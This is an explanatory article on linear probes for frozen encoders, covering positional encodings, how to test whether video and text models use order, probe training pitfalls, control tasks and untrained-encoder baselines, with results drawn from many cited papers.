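# Linear Probes on Frozen Encoders, and Removing Positional Encodings to Test Whether Order Is Used

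## What are a frozen encoder, a linear probe and a positional encoding?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence, a recording or a video clip, into vectors (lists of numbers). The vectors it produces at a given layer are its representation. A common way to find out what those vectors contain is to keep all the encoder's weights fixed and train a very simple classifier on the vectors alone. The fixed network is called a frozen encoder, and the classifier is called a linear probe.

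In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare three video encoders trained on unlabelled clips. They froze each encoder, averaged its output vectors into one vector per clip, and trained a linear classifier to identify the action in clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of short videos in 400 action classes. Their own encoder, LeVJEPA, reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for Meta's V-JEPA 2 and 37.4% for VideoMAEv2. Random guessing would be right about 0.25% of the time, so the averaged vectors clearly contain a lot of information about the actions.

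The Kinetics scores don't show whether the encoder keeps a record of frame order, because a swimming pool in a single frame strongly suggests swimming, whatever order the frames arrive in. Kuhn and colleagues also tested the three encoders on Something-Something-v2, which depends more on motion, and the ranking reversed, with VideoMAEv2 at 43.6%, V-JEPA 2 at 42.5% and LeVJEPA at 40.4%. But for that dataset they used an attentive probe, a small trained attention module that reads all the output vectors instead of their average. The reversal therefore can't be attributed to the dataset alone, and motion involves more than the order of frames.

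*Asleep at the Wheel (2026)*, a paper on driving video, uses a typical set-up. The encoder, V-JEPA 2, has fixed weights and turns each clip into a series of vectors of 1,024 numbers. Averaging (one form of pooling) reduces the series to a single vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the probe's input. A linear probe on such a vector $h$ computes $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$. For each class, it adds a constant to a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, and the softmax function converts the results into probabilities. With 400 classes, a linear probe has 410,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 300 million in an encoder of this size.

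Linear classifier probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer they examined in image networks such as Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They compared the probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places at once without changing the network.

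### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining trains a network on a task whose correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it. It has three common forms.

MoCo v3 (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) is an example of contrastive pretraining. It encodes two random crops of the same image. The loss falls when the vectors of the two crops are similar and when each differs from the vectors of other images in the same batch. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent what the two crops have in common.

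In masked reconstruction, a network is given part of the input and learns to fill in the rest. VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, hides 90 to 95% of a clip and learns to restore the missing pixels. Neighbouring frames look so similar that the network could fill in a patch missing from one frame by copying it from the next. Kuhn and colleagues explain that VideoMAE prevents this by hiding the same region in every frame.

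V-JEPA 2 uses the third form, prediction in representation space. It too hides parts of a clip, but Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it to predict the vectors of the missing parts instead of their pixels. They avoided pixels because much of a scene's detail, down to each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable, while the path of a moving object is predictable. The encoder processes the visible parts, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors of the missing parts. The target vectors come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own. A later model in the family, V-JEPA 2.1 (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), extends the loss to the visible parts as well.

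None of these objectives directly requires the encoder to represent the order of frames. The masked ones come closer, because filling a gap depends on where the gap is, and V-JEPA 2's predictor receives a marker for the location of each missing patch. LeVJEPA matches differently cropped views of one clip that all cover the same stretch of time, and its loss neither requires the encoder to keep the order of frames nor penalises it for doing so. One therefore has to measure whether the representation contains order.

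### Tokens, attention and layers

The video encoders above are all transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. A transformer cuts its input into tokens. In text, a token is usually a piece of a word. V-JEPA 2 uses blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames. LeVJEPA uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels from single frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels gives 3,136 tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a vector.

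Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$, which gives a score for each pair. It divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the keys, since large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training stalls. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

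$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

A transformer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and joins their results. The original model used eight. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using the same weights at every position. Attention and the feed-forward network together form one layer, and the original encoder had six layers. A residual connection adds the input of each attention or feed-forward step to its output, which helps information from lower layers reach higher ones. The encoder's output, like its input, is one vector per token.

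The original encoder uses bidirectional attention, in which every token attends to all the others, earlier and later. A model that generates text one token at a time uses causal attention instead, because otherwise it could use the words it has to predict during training. A mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever token $j$ comes after token $i$, and the softmax turns that into a weight of zero. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write both cases as one algorithm in which only the mask differs.

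Video encoders can mix bidirectional and causal attention. LeVJEPA uses block-causal attention, in which patches attend to every patch in their own frame and in earlier frames, but not to later frames. Kuhn and colleagues report that this does not reduce accuracy, with 51.2% on ImageNet against 50.7% for the bidirectional version. But ImageNet consists of still photographs, which they repeat along the time axis to make a clip, so the comparison cannot show how the mask affects the handling of motion.

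Apart from the mask, attention scores depend only on the contents of the token vectors, not on the tokens' positions. Without an added position signal, a bidirectional encoder treats a sentence as a bag of words and a clip as a bag of patches.

### Positional encodings

The added signal is the positional encoding. Different kinds enter the computation at different places, which affects how they can be removed.

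An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different frequencies. For position $pos$ and a model with vectors of length $d$, the entries are

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right).$$

The sinusoids' wavelengths run from $2\pi$ to $10000\cdot 2\pi$, so some entries change quickly from one token to the next and others barely change over a long text. "Attention Is All You Need" uses sinusoids because a shift by a fixed number of positions is then a linear operation on the encoding, which the paper hypothesizes will make relative position easy to learn. The paper also tested a learned table with one trainable vector per position. The results were nearly identical, but such a table has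 no entries for positions beyond its fixed length.

Relative encodings describe the distance between two tokens instead. They enter inside the attention step, where tokens meet in pairs. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learned a vector for each distance up to a limit and added it to the keys and the values. In their translation tests the addition to the keys did all the work: leaving out the one to the values changed nothing. A relative bias is simpler still. It is a single learned number $b_{j-i}$ for each distance, which the network adds to the score:

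$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+b_{j-i}.$$

The language model T5 works this way (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). *Translution* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several image networks that do the same, including Swin Transformer.

Rotary encoding, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, adds nothing at all. It rotates. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take an angle of 30 degrees per step. A query at position 2 turns by 60 degrees and a key at position 5 by 150, so the rotation has changed the angle between them by 90 degrees. At positions 10 and 13 the change is again 90 degrees. A dot product depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them,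 and rotation leaves lengths alone, so only the distance between the tokens affects the score. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding (2021)* writes this out for one pair. With the query $q_m$ at position $m$ and the key $k_n$ at position $n$ as complex numbers, the score before scaling is

$$\text{Re}\!\left[q_m\,k_n^{*}\,e^{\mathrm{i}(m-n)\theta}\right],$$

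where $\theta$ is the angle per step, the star marks the complex conjugate and Re the real part. The positions appear only as the difference $m-n$.

*Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary encoding as now a core part of transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Video needs a version with three axes. In V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues divide the numbers of each vector into three roughly equal groups and rotate one group by the token's position in time, one by its vertical position and one by its horizontal position. The first V-JEPA used an absolute encoding made of sines and cosines. Assran and colleagues found that the rotary version made training more stable for the largest models.

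An absolute encoding is combined with the token's vector at the input, and the residual connections carry it through the layers. A relative bias or a rotation is applied again in each layer and changes only the attention scores. Those scores determine how much weight each value vector gets, so position can still affect the output vectors indirectly.

### Decodable, used, needed

The question about the first frame is three separate questions. The first is whether order is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the order of frames from the representation better than suitable baselines can. The second is whether the model uses order, meaning that changing the order information changes some stated output. The third is whether the task needs order, or whether it could be solved from the frames in any order.

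A linear probe can decode information from a frozen encoder that the full system does not use in its answers. A recent experiment found this for speed rather than order. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) attached a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to a language model to answer questions about video. They tested it on 540 items about relative playback speed, each with three possible answers, so guessing gives 33.3%. A linear probe on the frozen features got 86.7% right. After ordinary training on captions and question–answer pairs, the full system got 33.7% right, and it gave the same answer to a clip and a re-timed copy of it 89% of the time.

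Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training material. Captions and questions name a few attributes of a clip, and most such items can be answered from one frame, so the training task did not require information about speed. They then added clips whose correct answers depended on transformations such as a change of speed. With the same frozen encoder, the system's score on the 540 items rose to 92.8%.

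What a linear probe can decode also depends on its input. Kim and colleagues ran clips forwards and backwards through V-JEPA and through SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text. A linear probe identified the direction of time correctly in 80.8% of cases from V-JEPA and 65.3% from SigLIP. SigLIP processes each frame on its own, so reversing a clip only changes the order of its vectors. The probe had access to the token positions and could classify the direction by comparing them. If it had received only the average over all tokens, its input from SigLIP would have been the same for forward and backward clips.

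Whether order is needed depends on the task and its data, and one way to test this is to train a model that never receives positions. Shaw and colleagues did so for English-to-German translation. Without position vectors, the model's score fell from 25.8 to 12.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. So translation needs word order, though the model's output still partly overlapped with the reference.

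## How is a linear probe trained, and what does its score measure?

Training a linear probe takes little compute because the encoder processes each input only once and the probe then learns from the stored vectors. The procedure has few steps, but most involve a choice that can change the score.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve facts from a prompt, used a linear probe to look for order in text. Each prompt listed 20 objects and the lettered box that held each one. The probe predicted a box's place in the list, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The study froze three 30-layer language models and recorded the 1,280-number vector that entered layer 15 at the token for the box's letter. It standardised these vectors, fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 of them from 1,000 prompts, and tested it on 1,000 new prompts. It ran the procedure eight times,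 with new prompts each time, to measure how much the accuracy varied.

### From vectors to a score

Researchers fix the encoder's weights and turn off random components such as dropout, so that the same input always gives the same vectors. If the label describes a whole image or clip, they then pool the token vectors into a single vector $h$.

Standardising puts the entries of $h$ on a common scale by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the training data, so that $z=(h-\mu)/\sigma$. Test vectors use the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

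Multinomial logistic regression is the softmax classifier described earlier, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$. The probability of class $k$, and the loss over $n$ training examples with correct classes $y_i$, are

$$p_k(z)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}},\qquad L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(z_i)+\lambda\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

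The first term of the loss is large when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. Many papers give the strength of this penalty as a number $C$, following the software library scikit-learn, where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The loss has no local minima other than the global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution as it can with a deep network.

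The probe predicts the class with the highest value of $w_k\cdot z+b_k$, so the boundary between two classes is flat (a straight line if $z$ has two entries, a plane if it has three). A high score on new data means flat boundaries separate the classes well.

Suppose an encoder describes each frame by only two numbers, and a clip of three frames gives (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 2). If the training data have means (1, 3) and standard deviations (1, 2), the standardised vector is (1, −0.5). A partly trained probe for three actions might then compute the following:

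| Class | Weights | Constant | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.844 |
| Skiing | (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | 0.042 |
| Running | (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.114 |

The probe predicts swimming, with probability 0.844. The clip adds −ln 0.844 = 0.17 to the sum in the loss if it shows swimming, and 2.17 if it shows running. Gradient descent changes $w_k$ by the learning rate times $(1-p_k)z$ for the correct class and $-p_k z$ for the others. It changes the constants in the same way, but without the factor $z$. If the clip shows running, one step with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty raises the score for running from 0 to 1.99 and its probability from 0.11 to 0.84.

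### Choosing the layer

Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rose with depth in networks trained for a single classification task, but this pattern often doesn't hold in large pretrained transformers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. In eight of the nine language models, probes on the output of the layer at 60% depth were more accurate than probes on the final layer, by up to 1.3 percentage points. Probes on the vectors entering the feed-forward network at that depth did better still, with gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models.

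In the vision models, the gain depended on how hard the new dataset was. With a DINOv2 encoder, probing the best location instead of the final output raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of hand-drawn sketches. These figures are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by its test accuracy. The best location in the vision models was usually inside the feed-forward network, where vectors generally have more entries than the layer's output. A probe there therefore has more weights, which may account for part of the gain.

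### Pooling, and what an average loses

Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra token with no image content of its own. It collects information from the patches through attention, so its output vector can summarize the image. A linear probe can take either this vector or the average of the patch vectors as input. The difference in score can be small. For one masked autoencoder, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) measured 67.7% on ImageNet with the class token and 66.7% with the average. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits a probe to each and reports the higher score in its main comparison. Odonnat and colleagues always averaged the patch vectors because some of their models have no class token.

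Averaging matters much more when the question is about order. If the encoder processes each frame separately, as SigLIP does, the example clip has the same average, (2, 2), when played backwards. A clip of three identical frames at (2, 2) would also have that average, so the average doesn't show whether the frames change.

One could instead join the three vectors end to end. The clip then becomes (1, 0, 3, 2, 2, 4) forwards and (2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0) backwards. Subtracting the first entry from the fifth gives +1 forwards and −1 backwards. If the first number in each frame's vector rises over time in most clips, a probe can learn the direction of time from each frame's position in the long vector, even though the encoder never processed two frames together. Joining the vectors also multiplies the number of weights by the number of frames. With 16 frames of 1,024 numbers each, the probe has 16,384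 weights per class.

If a video encoder receives positional encodings, reordering the frames may change its token vectors, so their average can still contain information about order. A probe on the average can use only the order information in those vectors. A probe on the concatenated vectors can also use each vector's place in the concatenation, so its score alone doesn't show which source it used.

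*OctoSense* (2026), a robot perception paper, compared image encoders with V-JEPA 2.1 on eight-frame windows. It ran the image encoders on each frame separately, joined their tokens in frame order, and then used trained modules to make the predictions. A module can use the order of the tokens only if it distinguishes their positions, for example by adding its own positional encoding. Readers need to know what the module receives to interpret a motion score in this kind of comparison.

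### Scaling, penalties and data splits

A probe trained on standardised vectors is still linear because its weights can absorb the scaling after training, as He, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. But standardising changes how the penalty affects different entries. An entry with large values needs only a small weight to influence the score, so without standardising, the penalty falls mostly on entries with small values. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, found that normalising the vectors made no difference for some encoders, such as DINO, and greatly improved accuracy for others, such as MaskFeat.

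*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal images, uses the same penalty for every encoder and does not standardise the features. These settings may suit some encoders better than others, and the paper warns that other choices could change close comparisons. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) instead tunes the penalty for each probe. It takes 50 training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and holds out 10% of them to choose among three penalty strengths. It then refits the probe on all 50,000 images and tests it on ImageNet's validation images.

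The test data should not be used to make such choices. Otherwise the reported score is the best of several attempts on the same examples and tends to be too high. *VISReg* (2026) tried 13 learning rates on each of eight datasets and reported the best test accuracy. Researchers usually report ImageNet results on its validation set, so choosing settings on that set creates the same problem. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore never uses ImageNet to choose settings. *DINOv3* (2025) chooses them on the validation set but also reports results on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of images, which would reveal a probe that had merely fitted the validation set.

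A random split can leak information too. Two clips from the same recording share a background, lighting and a camera, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the probe can succeed by recognising the recording. Splitting by source avoids this by keeping all clips from one recording, or all recordings from one person, on the same side of the split. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) used grouped cross-validation for this purpose, dividing its groups into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. *Shifting Mechanisms* also kept the 20 examples from each prompt together.

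### Nearest neighbours, attentive probes and fine-tuning

Nearest-neighbour evaluation stores the vectors of the labelled training images and gives a new image the most common label among the closest stored vectors, without training a classifier. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), for example, scales every vector to length one and measures closeness by the angle between vectors. Every direction in the representation counts towards the distance, including directions irrelevant to the task, whereas a linear probe can give those a weight of zero.

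An attentive probe learns how to pool. In its simplest form it has one learned vector $u$, the query, and a learned matrix $W_V$. From token vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$ it computes

$$a_i=\frac{e^{u\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot h_j}},\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,W_V h_i ,$$

and a linear classifier then uses $y$. Averaging is the special case in which every $a_i$ is $1/N$ and $W_V$ changes nothing. Since the weights $a_i$ depend on the input, the probe can concentrate on the patches that show the object. It still computes a sum over tokens, which is the same in any order, so it too needs a positional encoding if it is to use the order of the tokens directly.

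Fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights along with the classifier, so it tests how good a starting point the encoder is for further learning. *Attention, Please!* compares the four methods on ImageNet, using fine-tuning results from the encoders' original papers. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers with about 87 million and 304 million weights.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
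|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 76.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | – |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% | – |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 85.3% | 86.6% | 87.1% | – |

The choice of probe changes how encoders rank. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, scores higher than CAPI with a linear probe but slightly lower with an attentive one. CAPI was trained to predict hidden patches. Such encoders tend to gain most from learned pooling because their training shaped the patch vectors and not a summary of the image. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) reports a similar effect for sound and video, where its encoder came first in all six comparisons with an attentive probe but in only four with a linear probe on averaged vectors.

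The gain doesn't come simply from having more weights. In *Attention, Please!*, a small attentive probe reached 70.3% on the MAE encoder with a little over 200,000 weights, while the linear probe had almost four times as many. But attentive probes vary widely in power. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) uses a single learned query followed by a linear classifier. For video, *DINOv3* uses a four-layer transformer, and notes that so much training makes differences between encoders less visible. With that probe, the DINOv3 encoder scored 70.1% on Something-Something-v2, against 73.8% for V-JEPA 2. DINOv3 encodes each frame separately, so any comparison between frames must have happened in the probe.

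### Why masked autoencoders looked weak

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the masked autoencoder (MAE), listed in the table, to restore images from which they had removed 75% of the patches. With a linear probe, their ViT-L encoder reached 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, below the 77.6% of MoCo v3, a contrastive method. After fine-tuning, MAE scored higher, with 85.9% against 84.1% for MoCo v3.

To find out why, He and colleagues trained the last few layers and left the others frozen. In the version of MAE that they used for most tests, the linear probe scored 73.5%. Training the last layer along with the classifier raised this to 81.0%. They concluded that MAE's features are strong but not linear, meaning that the information is there but takes a little more computation to use.

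The pretraining set-up can also change a linear probe's score. MAE has a decoder, a second network that turns the encoder's vectors back into pixels and is used only during pretraining. When He and colleagues lengthened the decoder from one layer to eight, linear probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at about 85%. Their explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so a longer decoder handles more of the reconstruction and leaves the encoder's output more suitable for recognition.

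Marks and colleagues instead attribute most of the gap between probing and fine-tuning to architecture. They found that vision transformers generally gain more from fine-tuning than ResNets, an older kind of image network, and that MoCo v3 and DINO also gained more with a transformer than with a ResNet. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, since He and colleagues used a ViT-L for both MAE and MoCo v3. MAE and DINO also share an architecture in the table above, yet MAE gains 15.9 points from the linear probe to fine-tuning and DINO gains only 5.5.

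More recent encoders score much higher under linear probes. *DINOv3* reports 88.4% on ImageNet for its largest model, which has seven billion weights and was trained without labels. In the same comparison, SigLIP 2 reached 89.1% and PEcore 89.3%, both trained with text. With an alternative set of labels for the same images, all three score between 90.4% and 90.5%, so ImageNet now hardly separates the best encoders. Their scores still differ on harder datasets such as iNaturalist 2021, where the task is to identify species of plants and animals. DINOv3 scored 89.8% there, PEcore 87.0% and SigLIP 2 82.7%.

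### Four sources of error

A single accuracy figure doesn't show why a probe makes mistakes. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, divide the error of a probe into four parts:

- **Approximation error** remains even if one trains the encoder and the probe together, with labels and unlimited data. It reflects the limits of the architecture.
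- **Usability error** arises because pretraining didn't arrange the information so that a linear probe can use it.
- **Probe generalisation error** arises because the probe learned from a limited number of labelled examples.
- **Encoder generalisation error** arises because the encoder itself learned from a limited number of examples.

Measuring these exactly would require new encoders trained on unlimited data, so Dubois and colleagues estimate them from one existing encoder by changing which images the probe is trained and tested on. Suppose a network of the same architecture, trained with labels, misclassifies 1% of its own training images, while the probe misclassifies 8% of the images it learned from. A probe tested on images that the encoder saw in pretraining but the probe did not misclassifies 22%, and one tested on entirely new images misclassifies 25%. The successive differences,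 starting from zero, give 1 point of approximation error, 7 of usability error, 14 of probe generalisation error and 3 of encoder generalisation error.

Dubois and colleagues applied this to 169 pretrained vision models and recorded 30 design choices for each. Usability error was the largest part of the error in the early models. It fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mainly through contrastive learning, and probe generalisation error has since become the largest part. MAE and other generative models still had high usability errors, which agrees with He and colleagues' account. The comparisons are mostly observational, because Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the models themselves, and the estimates work only when the probe's training images were also part of the pretraining data.

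There is often a trade-off between usability and probe generalisation. Longer vectors give a linear probe more ways to separate the classes, but also more ways to fit chance patterns in the training examples. For one small vision transformer, cutting the representation from 1,536 numbers to 384 barely changed accuracy with all of ImageNet's labels (77.3% and 77.0%), but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labelled images per class. The number of labels can also change which encoder scores best. A SwAV model beat an MSN model by 76% to 74% with all the labels, but lost by 37% to 63% with three per class. Comparing probe scores across studies therefore requires knowing how many labelled examples each probe was trained on.

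### Do probe scores predict performance elsewhere?

Researchers often use an encoder's probe score on ImageNet to predict how well it will do on other tasks. Marks and colleagues tested this with 26 models and 11 other image datasets. They ranked the models by each evaluation method on ImageNet and compared these rankings with those on the other datasets, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. Linear probing was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.85 averaged over datasets and methods, followed by nearest neighbours at 0.84. When they normalised the vectors, the two methods ranked the models almost identically on ImageNet (0.99).

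Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels was a better predictor than linear-probe accuracy of which model would do best after fine-tuning on a new dataset. All predictions were weaker for datasets that changed the style of the images, such as from photographs to drawings, than for datasets with new categories. The study concerns only rankings, and a model's accuracy could be far lower on a new dataset than on ImageNet even if the order of the models stayed the same.

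All of these tasks were image classification. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether probe scores could predict how well an encoder supports playing Atari games. They froze encoders that had learned from recorded play and trained linear probes to predict whether a frame came with a reward and which action an expert player would take next. Across nine games, encoders with higher reward-probe scores also tended to support better play when a reinforcement learning algorithm used them. Training the probes took up to 600 times less computation than training the players.

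## When does a high or low probe score mislead?

Probe scores can rank encoders as long as better encoders score higher. But a high score alone doesn't show that an encoder has learned a property, because probes can score well for other reasons. A probe may learn the task from its own training examples, or it may rely on something that merely correlates with the label. The encoder may also score well just by preserving its input, which an untrained network could do almost as well.

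### Control tasks and selectivity

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always get the same label, so a probe can score well by learning each word's usual label. This only requires the encoder to preserve which word it received.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 tags of the real task, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "cat" drew the tag for verbs, it counted as a verb in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising the words one by one. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

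$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. On its first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly in the real task and 71.2% in the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its real-task score is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could memorise almost anything. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, while accuracy on the real task was still 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

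Selectivity can also distinguish representations whose probes have similar accuracies. The table compares linear probes on two layers of ELMo and on an untrained recurrent network that receives ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

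A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. But it is much worse at memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned about context.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score reflects the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. A representation that keeps words clearly apart makes random tags easier to learn, so the control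 score depends partly on the encoder. Even when selectivity is low, the score shows only that the probe could have memorised the real task.

### Untrained encoders as a baseline

An encoder can preserve its input without any training. Multiplying a vector of 256 numbers by a random 256-by-256 matrix scrambles it, but the matrix almost certainly has an inverse, and a linear probe can build that inverse into its weights. The probe can therefore decode from the scrambled vector whatever it could decode from the original. Random nonlinear layers may even help, because they add new combinations of the inputs.

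*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that linear probes scored about as well on an untrained molecule-generating network as on a trained one. They predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the untrained one, and for every other property the two scores were within 0.036 of each other. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate useful molecules, but the probes didn't measure that change. For other kinds of information, training does improve probe scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's vectors for their names. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on randomly initialised ones.

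For time series, untrained encoders can beat trained ones. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) pretrained an eight-layer transformer on about 680,000 series with each of seven self-supervised methods. They then trained a linear forecaster on each frozen encoder and on a frozen, randomly initialised one. Across seven datasets, the random encoder's mean squared error was as low or lower in 40 of the 49 comparisons with a pretrained encoder.

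Pretrained encoders did worst at forecasting. In anomaly detection, they won 33 of 35 comparisons on a measure that counts whole abnormal stretches, but only 19 of 35 on each of two other measures. In classification, they won 29 of 63. Linear probing alone does not seem to explain the poor forecasting results, because after fine-tuning, the pretrained networks beat networks trained from scratch in only 3 of 35 comparisons. When Major and colleagues varied the depth, a 24-layer encoder forecast better than the 8-layer one in only 3 of 21 comparisons.

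Information about position can also pass through random weights. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 3 a list of nine numbered sentences and added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to the activations of one sentence. They then used a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. In the 32-billion-weight model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time before any pretraining and 99.1% of the time after it.

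Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels from the untrained model, and it scored 11.3%. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, shuffling leaves no rule that could carry over from one example to the next. A shuffled-label score near chance therefore rules out some faults in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into the training data, but it does not show that the encoder learned anything. The probe on the untrained model passed this check, and its 37.2% came entirely from the architecture and random weights.

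These probes did not transfer well to reformatted text. Rubin and colleagues trained probes on three other randomly initialised networks, with a disturbance twice as strong, and then fixed the probes' weights. The probes scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but between 11.1% and 12.2%, which is about chance, on the same sentences without the numbering. Removing the numbering also shortened the text and moved the tokens, so the missing numbering may not be the only cause of the drop. The drop means that a probe score applies only to inputs like those used to train and test the probe. It doesn't show that the information had disappeared, because a probe trained on the new format might have found it.

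### Can an encoder add information?

Information theory helps explain why untrained encoders do so well. The mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$ is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The data-processing inequality states that no function $f$ of an input $S$ can contain more information about the label than the input itself:

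$$I(T;f(S))\le I(T;S).$$

A frozen encoder computes its representation from the input alone, so, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, it cannot add information about the label, however well it was trained. If it also gives every input a different representation, the input can in principle be recovered, and the representation contains as much information about the label as the input does. Under that assumption, the language model BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of a randomly initialised copy of BERT, if it also keeps all sentences distinct. Pooling can break the assumption, because averaging can give a clip and its reversed copy the same representation.

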